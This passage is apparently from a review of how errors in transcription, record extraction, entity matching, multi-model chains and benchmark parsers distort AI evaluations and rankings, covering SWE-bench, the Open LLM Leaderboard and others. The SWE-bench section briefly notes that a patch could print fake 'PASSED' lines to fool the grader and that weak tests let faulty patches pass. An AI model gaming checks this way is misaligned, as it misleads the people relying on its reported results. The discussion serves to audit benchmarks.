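|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 33.6% | 36.1% | 14–16 |
| ThyVoice | 35.5% | 34.9% | 14 |
| AssemblyAI | 37.2% | 48.3% | 14 |
| PyannoteAI | 39.5% | 44.8% | 75 |
| OpenAI | 47.2% | 61.1% | 71 |
| Deepgram | 55.1% | 58.7% | 26 |

When each speaker must keep a lasting identity, ThyVoice ranks ahead of ElevenLabs, PyannoteAI ahead of AssemblyAI, and Deepgram ahead of OpenAI. The number of identities a system finds is a poor guide to its error rate, because it can merge some people and split others and still reach a plausible count. AssemblyAI found 14 identities, close to the true number, but its error rate rose by 11 points.

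ThyVoice's first place calls for some caution, partly because its makers ran the test. ElevenLabs' figure is an average of three runs that ranged from 34.6% to 37.6%, and the best of these beat ThyVoice's only run. ThyVoice's lead is far larger on the dinner parties (55.2% against 74.2%), but those come from only two sessions. The commercial systems all used the same outside service to match voices, which may account for part of their worse results.

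An experiment on 20 of the meetings shows how one bad voiceprint can cause errors later. When ThyVoice built its voiceprints only from stretches with a single voice, the error rate across meetings was 41.4%. When it also used stretches where people talked over each other, the rate rose to 67.8%. The error rate within each meeting hardly changed (42.5% and 42.9%), so someone checking the meetings one at a time would have seen almost no difference.

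### Two pipelines, 41 public figures

These studies measure transcription errors. *Quantifying the Sources of Instability in LLM-Based Stance Analysis of Public Discourse* (Chen, 2026) measures how much differences in transcripts can change a conclusion about a person.

Chen collected 256 YouTube interviews with 41 public figures, including investors, economists, central bankers and commentators, and ran each through two pipelines. The first took YouTube's captions, started a new turn after any pause of at least 1.5 seconds, and had a language model decide from the text whether each turn belonged to the guest or the interviewer. The second sent the audio to AssemblyAI to separate the voices. It then normally treated whoever spoke the most words as the guest.

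Both pipelines then used a regular expression to split the guest's words into sentences. A language model labelled each sentence as positive, negative or neutral, and as emphatic, hedged or neutral. For each guest, Chen calculated the correlation across interviews between negative and emphatic sentences. A positive correlation means the guest sounds more certain in the interviews where they are more negative.

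The correlation changed sign for 10 of the 41 guests when the pipeline changed. The table shows four of them.

| Guest | Interviews | Caption pipeline | Audio pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill Ackman | 4 | +0.88 | −0.52 |
| Christine Lagarde | 5 | +0.51 | −0.62 |
| Graham Allison | 5 | +0.44 | −0.87 |
| David Tepper | 4 | −0.46 | +0.61 |

A researcher using the first pipeline would have reported that Ackman grows more emphatic as he grows more negative, and one using the second would have reported the opposite. With only four interviews, a small change in one can reverse the correlation. The average change in correlation was 0.44 for guests with four or five interviews and 0.13 for the four guests with 16 or more, with no change above 0.19 in the latter group. This pattern is consistent with misattribution, because the same number of misattributed items shifts a short record more than a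 long one.

The share of negative sentences was steadier, changing by about six percentage points on average. Chen describes these shares as highly stable, which seems fair for the group as a whole, but a six-point change could easily reorder guests in a ranking by negativity.

The study design can't show which preprocessing step changed the results. The caption pipeline seems to have misattributed more of the interviewer's words to the guest. It also produced shorter sentences, averaging 10.2 words against 15.3, because YouTube's captions lack full stops. Chen acknowledges that the study cannot separate these two effects. The pipelines also used different speech recognisers, which is a third possible cause. Nobody checked either pipeline against the recordings, so the results show that the conclusions differ but not which are right.

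The method of labelling sentences affected the results even more than the pipeline did. Chen repeated the analysis using a list of keywords instead of the language model. On average, changing the labelling method moved a guest's correlation by 0.76, compared with 0.41 for changing the pipeline, and the two methods gave correlations with different signs in 49% of cases. Even for the economist Kenneth Rogoff, who had 17 interviews, changing the labelling method moved the correlation by 0.90, compared with 0.19 for changing the pipeline, so better speaker labels would have done little to resolve the uncertainty in his result.

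### Recognising people from their words

In apparent contrast, *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution* (Aggazzotti, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that programs could recognise speakers from transcripts about as well when the transcripts contained many errors.

Aggazzotti and colleagues tested whether programs could tell from transcripts of recorded telephone calls whether two speakers were the same person. To make the main test difficult, they used same-speaker pairs on different topics and different-speaker pairs on the same topic. They compared human transcripts with those of five speech recognisers, whose error rates ranged from 14% to 32%. A program's score was the probability that it rated a same-speaker pair as more alike than a different-speaker pair, so guessing would score 0.5. The best program in their main comparison scored 0.71 on the human transcripts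 and between 0.67 and 0.74 on the machine transcripts.

Most of the programs recognised speakers about as well as before even when the researchers transcribed the English calls with a German speech recogniser, which got about 90% of the words wrong. The recogniser tended to garble the same sounds in the same way, so the transcripts still reflected each speaker's habits. When the researchers replaced every word with the same random word, the programs still did better than chance, because some people habitually speak for longer at a time.

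This resilience doesn't carry over to attributing statements to speakers. A transcript of near-nonsense German may preserve a speaker's habits, but no extractor could recover a forecast from it. Aggazzotti and colleagues also gave the programs text already divided correctly between the speakers. For four of the recognisers, they cut the audio at times that people had marked, and the fifth transcribed each caller's channel separately. The pipeline therefore could not attribute one caller's sentence to the other. The researchers distinguish their task from working out who said what.

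The scores are also too low for naming speakers from text alone. At 0.74, a program ranks a different-speaker pair above a same-speaker pair about a quarter of the time. A podcast pipeline might do better because it has a short list of hosts and many hours of speech from each, but the experiments on telephone calls did not test that.

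## Extracting records, matching names and following errors downstream

A multiple-choice response contains one answer, but a transcript, scientific paper or directory page can contain dozens of items. The extractor has to find them all without knowing how many there are, collect the details that belong to each, and record who or what each is about.

### Why records go missing

A language model writes its list of records one token at a time and stops when it produces an end marker, which can come too early. The *American Medical Directory*, a register of US physicians, lists 120 or more on a typical page. If a model stops after 80, it still returns a well-formed list, and the pipeline continues. *The American Medical Directory Panel* (Dahl, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that repeats the call when a list of names is implausibly short. That check would catch a list of ten names,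 but probably not a list of 110. Output cut off by a length limit is usually easier to notice, because the last record is incomplete and the next program can't read it.

Models also make poor use of information in the middle of a long text. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) gives this weakness as one reason for dividing long tasks among several models.

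Vague inclusion rules can cause a model to miss items even in short texts. Wang, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable End-to-End Material Information Extraction from the Literature*, extracted data on alloys from 100 papers, which reported experiments on 396 materials. Their best pipeline missed 13. The model skipped seven untreated base materials and extracted the heat-treated versions instead. The other six appeared only in passing, such as an alloy heated for 30 minutes in a paper mainly about the two-hour version. Human readers might disagree about whether these count as separate materials, so a clearer rule could help more than a better model.

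Wang and colleagues compared three designs. A single pass through each paper missed 37 materials and invented 12. (The abstract counts all 49 as missed.) Some of the invented ones came from passages about other researchers' work, like the OpenAI revenue forecast that Chamath was only repeating. A four-stage pipeline that ended by checking the whole database against the paper raised the precision of the extracted values from 91% to 97% but missed 43 materials. During the check, phrases such as "the FSA specimen" appeared without the context that showed which alloy they meant, and the model merged or deleted alloys. The third design also required the model to record the source text for every value, which reduced the number of missed materials to 13.

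The four-stage pipeline without source records lost more materials than the single pass, but anyone who checked only the extracted values would have preferred the pipeline.

Checking the extracted records can't show how many are missing unless the source includes a total. The medical directory sometimes prints the number of physicians under a town's heading. Sean Morey Smith compared these counts for the largest cities with the output of a program that read the 1918 edition. According to Dahl and colleagues, the program kept 70% to 90% of single-line entries, depending on the state, and more than 92% of the entries in a manual check were perfect. A state with 1,250 such entries and 70% recall would yield 875 records, while one with 1,000 entries and 90% recall would yield 900. The state with fewer entries would rank first, and nearly all of its records would be right. Without printed totals,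 someone has to estimate the losses by searching a sample of the source for missed entries.

### One name for two people, two names for one

Entity resolution can fail in two ways. A false merge puts two parties' items on one list, and a false split divides one party's items between two lists. The table shows how each error changes an invented ranking of three researchers.

| Matching | Entry | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
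|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Jiwon Kim | 30 | 300 | 10.0 |
| Correct | Maria Rossi | 40 | 320 | 8.0 |
| Correct | Jae Kim | 20 | 80 | 4.0 |
| Kims merged | J. Kim | 50 | 380 | 7.6 |
| Rossi split | M. Rossi | 25 | 275 | 11.0 |
| Rossi split | Maria Rossi | 15 | 45 | 3.0 |

With correct matching, Rossi leads on papers and total citations, and Jiwon Kim leads on citations per paper. If the database shortens first names to initials, it merges the two Kims into one entry, "J. Kim", which leads on papers and total citations, while Rossi leads on citations per paper. If the database keeps the Kims apart but splits Rossi's papers across separate entries, Jiwon Kim leads on papers and total citations, and "M. Rossi" leads on citations per paper. Either error changes the leader of all three rankings, even though no papers are lost.

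A false merge adds two parties' counts together and gives them a combined average between their true averages, which raises the weaker party's score and lowers the stronger one's. A false split divides one party's records into two fragments. The weighted average of the fragments equals the party's true average, so unless both fragments have the same average, one scores higher than the party should. Each fragment also has a lower count than the whole, so chance affects its average more.

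Many rankings also require a minimum number of items. With a minimum of 30 papers, Rossi would disappear from this one.

These errors are unlikely to affect everyone equally. A program that matches people by surname and initial will more often merge the records of people with common surnames, and it will split the records of people who have changed their names. Records of hacking groups with several aliases, a problem in the cybersecurity audit, are also easy to split.

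The same errors occur with substances and documents. For *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) built a database of crystal measurements from published papers. In one false merge, the extractor assigned values for a mixed crystal containing lead titanate to pure lead titanate. They also warn that one paper saved under two filenames can enter a database as two sources. This false split makes a single measurement look as if a second paper had confirmed it.

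### Five ways to read a medical directory

Dahl and colleagues tested record extraction on the 1912 and 1921 editions of the medical directory, which have roughly 140,000 and 150,000 entries. Each entry gives a physician's name, birth year, medical school and other details in a line or two of abbreviations. They compared the results with a manual transcription in which two people typed every entry and a third reconciled the differences.

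The multimodal workflow used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that can read images as well as text. The parser applied a fixed set of rules, written with AI coding agents, to text from a commercial text-recognition program. The combined workflow reconciled the multimodal workflow's output with the parser's. The open workflow gave the same recognised text to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with downloadable weights. The fully open workflow also used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but replaced the commercial text-recognition program with an open-source one.

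| Workflow | 1912 precision | 1912 recall | 1921 precision | 1921 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal | 94.9% | 94.4% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Parser | 97.5% | 97.4% | 96.7% | 97.4% |
| Combined | 97.7% | 97.8% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| Open | 97.7% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| Fully open | 96.5% | 93.6% | 94.9% | 92.7% |

The two open workflows share every step after text recognition, so comparing them shows the effect of that one early step. Changing it lowered recall by 2.3 points in 1912 and 2.4 points in 1921, so the later steps did not make up for the loss. The parser's lead over the multimodal workflow is weaker evidence about rules and language models in general, because newer models might do better than Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google withdrew in June 2026.

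The first stage of the multimodal workflow read the recognised text to find towns and names, and the second read the page image to find biographical details. A program then joined their outputs. For 1921, the first stage had a recall of 91.6% and the second 92.7%. If a physician had to be in both outputs and the two stages failed independently, recall would have been about 85%. The joined table's recall was 94.1%, presumably because it kept physicians that only one stage had found. Its precision was lower than either stage's (94.1% against 95.4% and 95.6%), which fits the same explanation.

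The table that combined the multimodal workflow with the parser still lacked most of the physicians that the parser had missed. All five workflows also agreed less with the manual transcription on pages where the human transcribers had marked many entries as uncertain. Both results suggest that errors cluster on the same difficult material.

Misreading a town heading can do more harm than misreading a name. The heading gives the location of every physician listed below it, and it may be in another column or on the previous page. If a program misses the heading of a town with 40 physicians, it assigns all 40 to the previous town, and their own town disappears from the data. This happens even though the program has read every name correctly, and the mistake affects only 0.03% of the records in the 1921 comparison.

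The multimodal workflow seems to have had this problem. In 1921 it found 94% of the physicians, but its town names matched the manual transcription 86% to 89% of the time, compared with 95% to 97% for the parser and the combined table. So roughly one physician in 15 had a record with a different town name from the one in the manual transcription. A ranking of towns by number of physicians could be badly wrong even though the national total would be nearly right.

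The combined table also had high recall for counties, at 97.0% in 1921, but that figure is probably too high. Recall was 91.0% before the researchers applied a cleaning rule they had chosen by comparing results with the manual transcription.

### Agreement is not accuracy

The manual transcription has mistakes of its own, so the percentages in the table measure agreement. For the values on matched records, Dahl and colleagues give a simple formula, in which *e*ₘ is the machine's error rate and *e*ᵣ is that of the manual transcription:

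agreement = (1 − *e*ₘ) × (1 − *e*ᵣ)

If the machine and manual transcriptions agree on 97% of values and the manual one is wrong on 2%, the machine is wrong on about 1%. This estimate assumes that the errors are independent and never produce the same wrong value. If people and machines misread the same smudged digit in the same way, agreement will exceed accuracy.

The transcribers also worked from poorer scans and left out some entries. The main comparison excludes the pages where they recorded such gaps. Including those pages lowered precision for 1921 by about 1.6 points in every workflow, because physicians the transcribers skipped looked as if the machine had invented them.

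Comparing the two tables also required matching names. Dahl and colleagues linked records by page and name, and made no allowance for misspellings. A machine record for "Jon Smith" would not match a manual record for "John Smith", so one missing letter would count as both a missed physician and an invented one. The true numbers of missed and invented physicians may therefore be lower than the table suggests.

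Processing a page with the commercial text recognition and Gemini cost about €0.03, compared with €14.70 for manual entry, although the automated figure excludes the cost of engineering and review.

### Right numbers in the wrong places

Scientific papers are harder to extract records from than directories because a number means little without its context. Manoj and colleagues built a database of coefficients that describe how a voltage changes the way a crystal bends light. A usable record needs the number, the material, the direction within the crystal, and the measurement conditions, including whether the crystal was free to change shape.

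GPT-4o extracted values from the papers, and a set of rules then accepted, held or rejected each one. The researchers compared the output with 303 values that people had extracted from 16 papers. Precision was 51% and recall was 48%, so about half of the output values did not match the human-extracted values in at least one field. In an earlier run, precision was 74% when only the number had to match, and nearly half of the false records had the right number in the wrong slot.

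In three papers that were examined closely, the rules had accepted 112 values, of which 64 matched the reference in every field. Thirty were demonstrably defective, including eleven with the right number but the wrong direction, two with the wrong measurement condition, and four that were off by a factor of ten because of a confused unit. These were dense older papers, one of them a scan, so the defect rate for a typical modern paper is probably lower.

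A number check alone would pass many of these records. It would also miss errors in the context. For example, "5 kV/cm", an electric field strength, became a temperature of 5 kelvin. The extraction also picked up figures that a paper had cited from elsewhere or included for comparison. These made up 86 of the 402 values that the rules held or rejected.

Trying to find more records can lower precision. When Manoj and colleagues had the pipeline read page images as well as text, recall rose from 37% to 43%, but precision fell from 46% to 38%.

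To see how such errors affect rankings, the researchers simulated a scientific literature with 400 materials and about 1,300 records. When 15% of the records were wrong, errors made up 89% of the 20 largest values, which is where someone searching for the best material would look. When 5% were wrong, the share was 39%. The exact shares depend on the errors the researchers chose to simulate, but the same problem can affect any ranking by size, because a misplaced decimal point can make an ordinary value enormous and move it to the top.

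A ranking based on right-or-wrong grades is less vulnerable to single errors, because each item adds at most one to a party's score.

### Following errors from one step to the next

An error in an early step can damage everything after it. In an early version of the crystal pipeline, a step meant to repair spacing turned "PHYSICAL REVIEW" into "PHYS ICAL REVI EW" and broke up chemical formulas in the same way, so every later step worked on damaged text.

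Error rates for separate steps can't show how often this happens. In *AffToM*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a chain of language models to write questions about what people in videos believe and feel, then inspected 20 runs by hand. They found error rates of 3.67% for extracting events, 5.22% for describing the characters and their mental states, and 7.41% for building the questions.

The researchers judged each stage by its own criteria, so the apparent growth in errors along the chain may not be real. At the first stage, they checked details such as who interacted with whom and when an event began. At the last, they checked each link in statements about what one person believes another feels, which may be harder to get right. They did not report how many faulty questions came from faulty events. Hu and colleagues treat the audit as a diagnostic, and people checked the finished questions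 against the videos before any entered the benchmark.

Another approach is to remove a step and see whether the result improves. In *CV-18 NER*, Saidi, Elleuch and Bougares (2026) compared two ways to find people, places, dates and other named entities in Arabic speech. The first was a pipeline in which one model transcribed the recording and a second labelled the entities in the text. The second was a single speech model that wrote the transcript and the labels together. The label error rate in the table works like word error rate, but counts labels instead of words. The pipeline figures use the best of four labelling models.

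| Speech model | Pipeline: word errors | Pipeline: label errors | Single model: word errors | Single model: label errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 22.0% | 51.3% | 20.7% | 38.8% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 32.3% | 54.1% | 41.9% | 59.6% |
| AraBEST-RQ, 300 million parameters | 15.1% | 62.7% | 16.0% | 37.0% |
| AraBEST-RQ, 600 million parameters | 17.4% | 63.8% | 99.4% | 87.1% |

In the pipeline, the smaller AraBEST-RQ made fewer word errors than Whisper-medium but led to more label errors. Similarly, Parakeet differed from the reference on fewer words than Whisper but got the name Claude wrong more often. The kind of mistake may matter more than the number. AraBEST-RQ writes one letter at a time, so it may produce misspellings that weren't in the labelling model's training data, while Whisper's mistakes may be more likely to be real words.

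Saidi and colleagues conclude that removing the separate transcription step reduces the spread of errors. The results of the best single models support this, but the larger version of each speech model did worse without the pipeline, and the larger AraBEST-RQ failed almost completely. The designs also differed in training, because the labelling models learned only from correct transcripts. Training them on a recogniser's mistakes might have closed part of the gap. The experiment compares whole designs and doesn't trace individual mistakes from the transcript to a label.

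### Planted errors in a chain of models

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted individual errors and followed them through a chain of four roles, all played by GPT-4o-mini. The researcher copied figures from company filings, the analyst calculated changes and ratios, the writer produced a report of 300 to 500 words, and the reviewer checked that it was consistent. Each role saw only the previous role's text.

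After the first step, the experimenters altered 346 figures, changing dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. They then ran two detectors on the output of every step: GPT-4o, which had no access to the correct figures, and a program that compared the numbers in the text with the correct ones.

| Output | GPT-4o | Comparison program | At least one of the two |
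|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

An example about Boeing shows why errors get harder to detect as they move downstream. The researcher's notes put the company's costs at $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% rise from the wrong figure, and the writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions. The reviewer approves the report because it is internally consistent. A reader would have to undo the growth calculation to find the original error.

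The falling detection rates don't show that errors multiplied, because the experiment didn't count these secondary errors. The rates are shares of all 346 planted errors, so some errors counted as undetected may already have dropped out of the text. In a separate run with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no checks, 96.8% of the planted figures were present after the first step, 65.9% after the third and 60.7% at the end. The writer had probably left many of them out of a short report. However, a growth rate based on a wrong figure could remain in the report after the figure itself had gone.

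Singh and Pawar also tested where to place checks. Comparing the figures with the correct ones only at the end of the chain left 58.4% of the planted errors in the report. Making the same comparison after every handoff, and passing corrections on to the next role, left 16.2%. The first check alone caught 75.4% of the errors and all three together caught 76.9%, which is good evidence for checking early. But the final check could only report errors, not correct them, so the design accounts for part of the difference in remaining errors. The checks also had access to the correct figures, which most pipelines do not.

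The estimate that 89.3% of errors escape the third check is too high. The calculation appears to divide by all 346 planted errors, although only 24.6% of them were still in the text by the third step of that run. If everything the third check caught was an error still in the text, it caught about four in ten of those that remained.

### When later steps can repair an answer

In Singh and Pawar's chain, the later roles could not see the company filings. Barrak tested a chain in which every step could see the original question, and the later steps repaired many mistakes. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor gave its own answer after seeing the planner's, and a critic reviewed both. GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Pro filled these roles in eight arrangements.

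On AGIEval, a set of questions from standardised exams, GPT-4o's answers as planner were wrong in 213 of 526 cases, while the final answers from the same two arrangements were wrong in only about 84. In the arrangement that used GPT-4o for all three roles, about 23% of final answers were wrong, compared with about 40% of GPT-4o's answers as planner, so a second look seems to help even without a stronger model.

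In the other arrangement, Claude was the executor and Gemini the critic, and only 9% of the final answers were wrong. Gemini alone was wrong on 7.6% of these questions. Much of the repair may therefore have come from stronger models answering the question again from scratch, and adding the first two steps did not make the answers more accurate than Gemini's alone.

Later steps also changed some correct answers to wrong ones. Claude's repair rate was 10.01% as executor and 3.04% as critic, while its harm rate was 0.25% as executor and 1.90% as critic. Barrak doesn't state the denominator of these rates, so they are hard to compare with the error counts.

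The study credits much of the improvement to structured handoffs, in which each step passes on its answer in a fixed format and the system keeps a record. The largest gain was on programming questions, where three copies of Claude scored 61.4% in a simple chain and 97.6% in a structured one. But Claude's answers as planner in the structured chains were already about 96% correct before any handoff, so most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps a better prompt for the first step. On logic questions, the structured chains scored between 0.1 points lower and 3.8 points higher than the simple ones.

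Giving later steps access to the source can help correct the pipeline's own errors. For example, a model that can check the recording may detect that an earlier step credited a forecast to the wrong host. In a benchmark, however, a later step that sees the question might answer it itself, as xFinder sometimes did.

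## Published leaderboards that had to be corrected

Researchers who compare extractors on the same responses already suspect that the choice of extractor matters, but an extraction error on a public leaderboard can go unnoticed until someone suspects that scores people use every day are wrong.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023

Hugging Face, which hosts downloadable AI models, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard to compare them. In 2023 users noticed that LLaMA, Meta's language model, scored much lower on MMLU than its paper reported. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to how the code read the answers. The code behind the paper's figure compared the probabilities of the four option letters, while the leaderboard's code compared those of the full options, letter and text together.

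The largest LLaMA scored 63.6% with the first method and 48.8% with the second, which the leaderboard used. Falcon-40B, a rival model, fell only from 55.8% to 52.7%. The leaderboard therefore ranked it above every LLaMA model on this test, while the first method ranked it below two of them. Some weak models scored higher with the second method than with the first. The volunteers who maintained the evaluation code changed it to match the original, and Hugging Face began running all the models again.

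That autumn the company added three benchmarks and ran more than 2,000 models on them. One was DROP, whose questions about Wikipedia paragraphs require counting, sorting or arithmetic. A staff member, clefourrier (2023), was pleased to report in *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* that the rankings of pretrained models had hardly changed. But most models, including some that did well on the older benchmarks, scored below 10 out of 100 on DROP.

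Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, a post on what went wrong with DROP, gives an example in which the right answer was 10 and the model wrote "10", followed by two line breaks and a new passage that began with the word "Passage". The scoring program split text at spaces but not at line breaks, so it treated "10", the line breaks and "Passage" as a single word. It then converted numbers to a standard form, which turned the reference answer into "10.0", but it couldn't convert a number that was stuck to a word. After it removed the line breaks, it compared "10" with "10.0" as text, and they didn't match.

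The second fault was a stop sequence, like the one in the cybersecurity audit. The program ended each response at the first full stop, so it cut an answer of 12.25 to 12. No model had a correct decimal answer. It also let some responses run too long. Stronger models tended to copy the format of the examples in the prompt, so after the answer they began another passage and continued to its first full stop. DROP's score measures how many words the response shares with the reference, and the extra words lowered it. Some of the better models therefore scored worse than weaker ones.

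The team re-scored the stored responses using only the text before the first line break, and the DROP scores then correlated with those on other benchmarks, as expected. But re-scoring couldn't recover the missing digits in answers that had been cut off at the decimal point. Hugging Face estimated that a proper fix would require rerunning more than half of the examples, and it removed DROP from the leaderboard instead.

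### Mathematics answers in 2024 and 2025

The leaderboard's later mathematics test, MATH-Hard, had 1,324 difficult problems. The prompt showed five solved examples, each ending with "Final answer is", the answer, and "I hope it is correct." Models were supposed to end their responses the same way. A program searched for this sentence, passed the answer to the algebra program SymPy, and compared the result with the reference answer.

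In September 2024, a user named SandInTheDunes pointed out in the discussion *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly* that the model did far worse at mathematics than its base model. Somebody on Reddit had read the raw responses and found correct answers marked as invalid. The leaderboard's staff replied that this was intended, because the model had not followed the format in the examples. They expected a good model to do so, since people use examples to show a model how to lay out data. The user objected that the answers were correct and that Qwen would rank first if they were counted. The staff answered, "we'll keep this format choice for now", and closed the discussion.

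A second user, ChuckMcSneed, raised the same problem in October in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*. This time the staff quoted the exact pattern, again defended it as a test of learning from examples, and said they were considering a looser format.

Hugging Face replaced the Open LLM Leaderboard's parser for math answers in February 2025. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes the new parser and lists answers that the old one had lost at each of its three steps.

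The first step was finding the answer in the response. One response ended "Concluding he has 5 cars", with the 5 in a box. The old program found no answer because the response didn't contain the required sentence, but the new program returns 5.

Another response passed this step because it used the required sentence. Its answer was the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0. The old program kept only the 0 when it converted the equation into a form it could compare, while the new one keeps the whole equation.

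Other answers passed both steps but failed the comparison. The old program treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers. Whether six decimal places are enough is arguably a question for the grading rules, but the program also rejected "k = 1" when the reference answer was "1".

The staff's 2024 defence of the format rule therefore applied only to the first kind of failure. A model that followed the examples perfectly could still lose marks for answering with an equation, an interval or a matrix. The defence was reasonable for the responses people had complained about, but it may have delayed the discovery of the other two faults.

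Hugging Face re-evaluated all 3,751 submitted models. They gained 61 solved problems on average, or 4.66 percentage points, but the gains varied widely. Qwen models more than doubled their scores, and DeepSeek models, which usually put their answers in a box, almost tripled theirs. Some models gained nearly 90 points on the algebra problems. NVIDIA's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics table, with models derived from Qwen just below them.

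The overall ranking, which also included other tasks, kept the same top four, but some models further down the table of 3,751 entries rose by 200 places or more.

The new parser may also have faults. In Hugging Face's list of repaired answers, one response has a boxed answer of 41, but the new parser's reading is listed as 4. This could be a typo in the post.

### A comment mistaken for a test

A parser in SWE-bench, a benchmark for coding agents, marked wrong answers as correct, while the mathematics program mostly made the opposite error. In SWE-bench, an agent receives a real bug report from a Python project and writes a patch, a set of code changes. The benchmark then runs the project's tests on the patched code. Each task lists the tests that the patch should make pass and the tests that passed before and must still pass.

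The tests print their results in a log, and a short program called a parser uses regular expressions to find each test's name and result. In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the log had the name test_immutable_content_type on one line. The next line had a comment about the test, "Regression for #9362", followed by "ok". The parser took whatever came before "ok" as the name, so one of the task's lists requires a test called "Regression for #9362", which doesn't exist.

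Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, wrote a parser that searches back through earlier lines until it finds something that looks like a test name. They used it to correct the test lists for two versions of the benchmark, Lite and Verified, and then checked patches that agents had submitted. They also wrote extra tests because some of the original ones were too weak, a grading fault that even a perfect parser would not have caught. For example, one task asks for a function that handles missing data in either of two inputs, but the original test only covers data missing from both, so a patch that crashes when only one input has missing data can pass.

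| | Lite (300 tasks) | Verified (500 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with wrong test lists | 164 | 271 |
| Patches wrongly passed because of the parser | 64 | 79 |
| Patches wrongly passed because of weak tests | 170 | 92 |
| All wrongly passed patches | 176 | 169 |
| Agents whose rank changed | 18 of 44 | 11 of 45 |

The two causes overlap. On Lite, the separate counts add up to 234 but the total is 176, so 58 patches must be in both groups. The parser alone accounts for only six of the 176. On Verified, two patches are in both groups, and the parser alone accounts for 77 of the 169.

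More than half of the tasks had wrong lists, but the effect on scores was small. On Verified, 79 patches were affected across 45 agents, an average of fewer than two per agent, or about a third of a percentage point. Most of the wrong names were probably harmless because the parser makes the same error every time, so "Regression for #9362" in a new log still matches the list. The harm presumably comes from tests that the parser misses altogether, because a patch can't be rejected for failing a test that isn't on the list.

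A few patches can change the ranking near the top of a leaderboard. Amazon's agent had led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of the agent devlo with 54.2%, but they tied at 53.6% after both corrections. The published rank changes combine the effects of parser errors and weak tests, so they don't show how many the parser caused. Later accounts sometimes leave out the parser errors. For example, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) attributes the changed rankings to weak tests alone, and also swaps the percentages for Lite and Verified.

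Weak tests have since turned out to be by far the larger problem. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduced tougher tests for Verified. These tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that the original tests had accepted. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. The five leading agents lost 14.56 points on average, compared with 0.70 under the corrections in *UTBoost*.

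*UTBoost* started from patches that had passed, so it could not find correct patches that the parser had wrongly marked as failing. Other studies did find correct work marked as failing. In *SWE-Cycle* (2026), an agent set up the Apache Lucene project correctly and all 108 tests passed, but the parser was written for the output of a different build tool and scored the work zero. Nearly a third of the disagreements between that study's automatic script and its judge came from failures of this kind in the evaluation pipeline.

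*MemGym* (2026) fixed five faults in SWE-bench's evaluation code to use it on other projects. With the fixes, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 129 to 166 of 500 tasks, and GPT-OSS-120B's rose from 77 to 92. Claude's lead therefore grew from 52 tasks to 74. Only some of the five faults were in parsers, and one of the others was a time limit too short for downloading the test environment.

### What became of SWE-bench

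The Django parser still had the same weakness in early November 2026. SWE-bench's *Harness API*, the published documentation of its code, shows that the parser takes the text before "ok" on a single line as the test's name. A comment in the code reads, "This is very brittle, we should do better". The documented code does not include the corrected parser from *UTBoost*.

The code has other safeguards. If the parser finds no results and the log has no sign that the tests ran, the run doesn't count as a pass. Because a patch could print its own "PASSED" lines, the code also compares the log with the exit status, a number the test program returns when it finishes. Another check flags runs in which the computer environment probably broke. The flag appears in the report but doesn't change the score, so a broken environment still counts against the agent.

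By February 2026, the parser was no longer the main reason to distrust SWE-bench Verified. That month, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model often failed and found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. The rate for all 500 problems is probably lower, since the audited ones were selected because a model struggled with them. All the leading models OpenAI tested could also reproduce parts of some problems or solutions from memory.

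OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which then also needed a clean-up. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing problems that automatic audits had flagged, producing a set of 642 tasks, nearly all of which the leading models already solve.

The research group Epoch AI labels the older benchmark "Flawed" but still runs it. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page says that it leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers, and estimates that this changes a typical score by about 0.1 points. A February 2026 entry in the page's dated list of changes records a major upgrade after which scores rose significantly, and the default graph now shows only results from after that date. Readers can tell from the list whether a model improved or the test changed, which they couldn't do if new scores had simply overwritten the old ones.

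### Faults at the companies that serve the models

A leaderboard with a perfect parser can still record a wrong score if the response is damaged before it reaches the parser. Many evaluators pay a company, called a provider, to run open models and return the responses over the internet. In a newsletter post on running benchmarks, Epoch AI calls faults at providers the biggest source of evaluation errors.

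Epoch AI sent the same 198 science questions to several open models through different providers and averaged four runs. Every model's score varied with the provider. The researchers found several causes:

- Some providers refused requests because too many were arriving.
- Some returned empty responses, or broke them off before the length limit.
- Some had a lower length limit than they advertised.
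- One provider, reached through an intermediary service, never received the setting for how much the model should reason, so the low, medium and high settings all performed the same.

How much a refusal distorts a score depends on which questions count in the denominator. To compare providers, Epoch AI retried each question up to three times and counted any remaining error as a wrong answer. For its own published benchmark results, it normally repeats failed requests until no errors are left.

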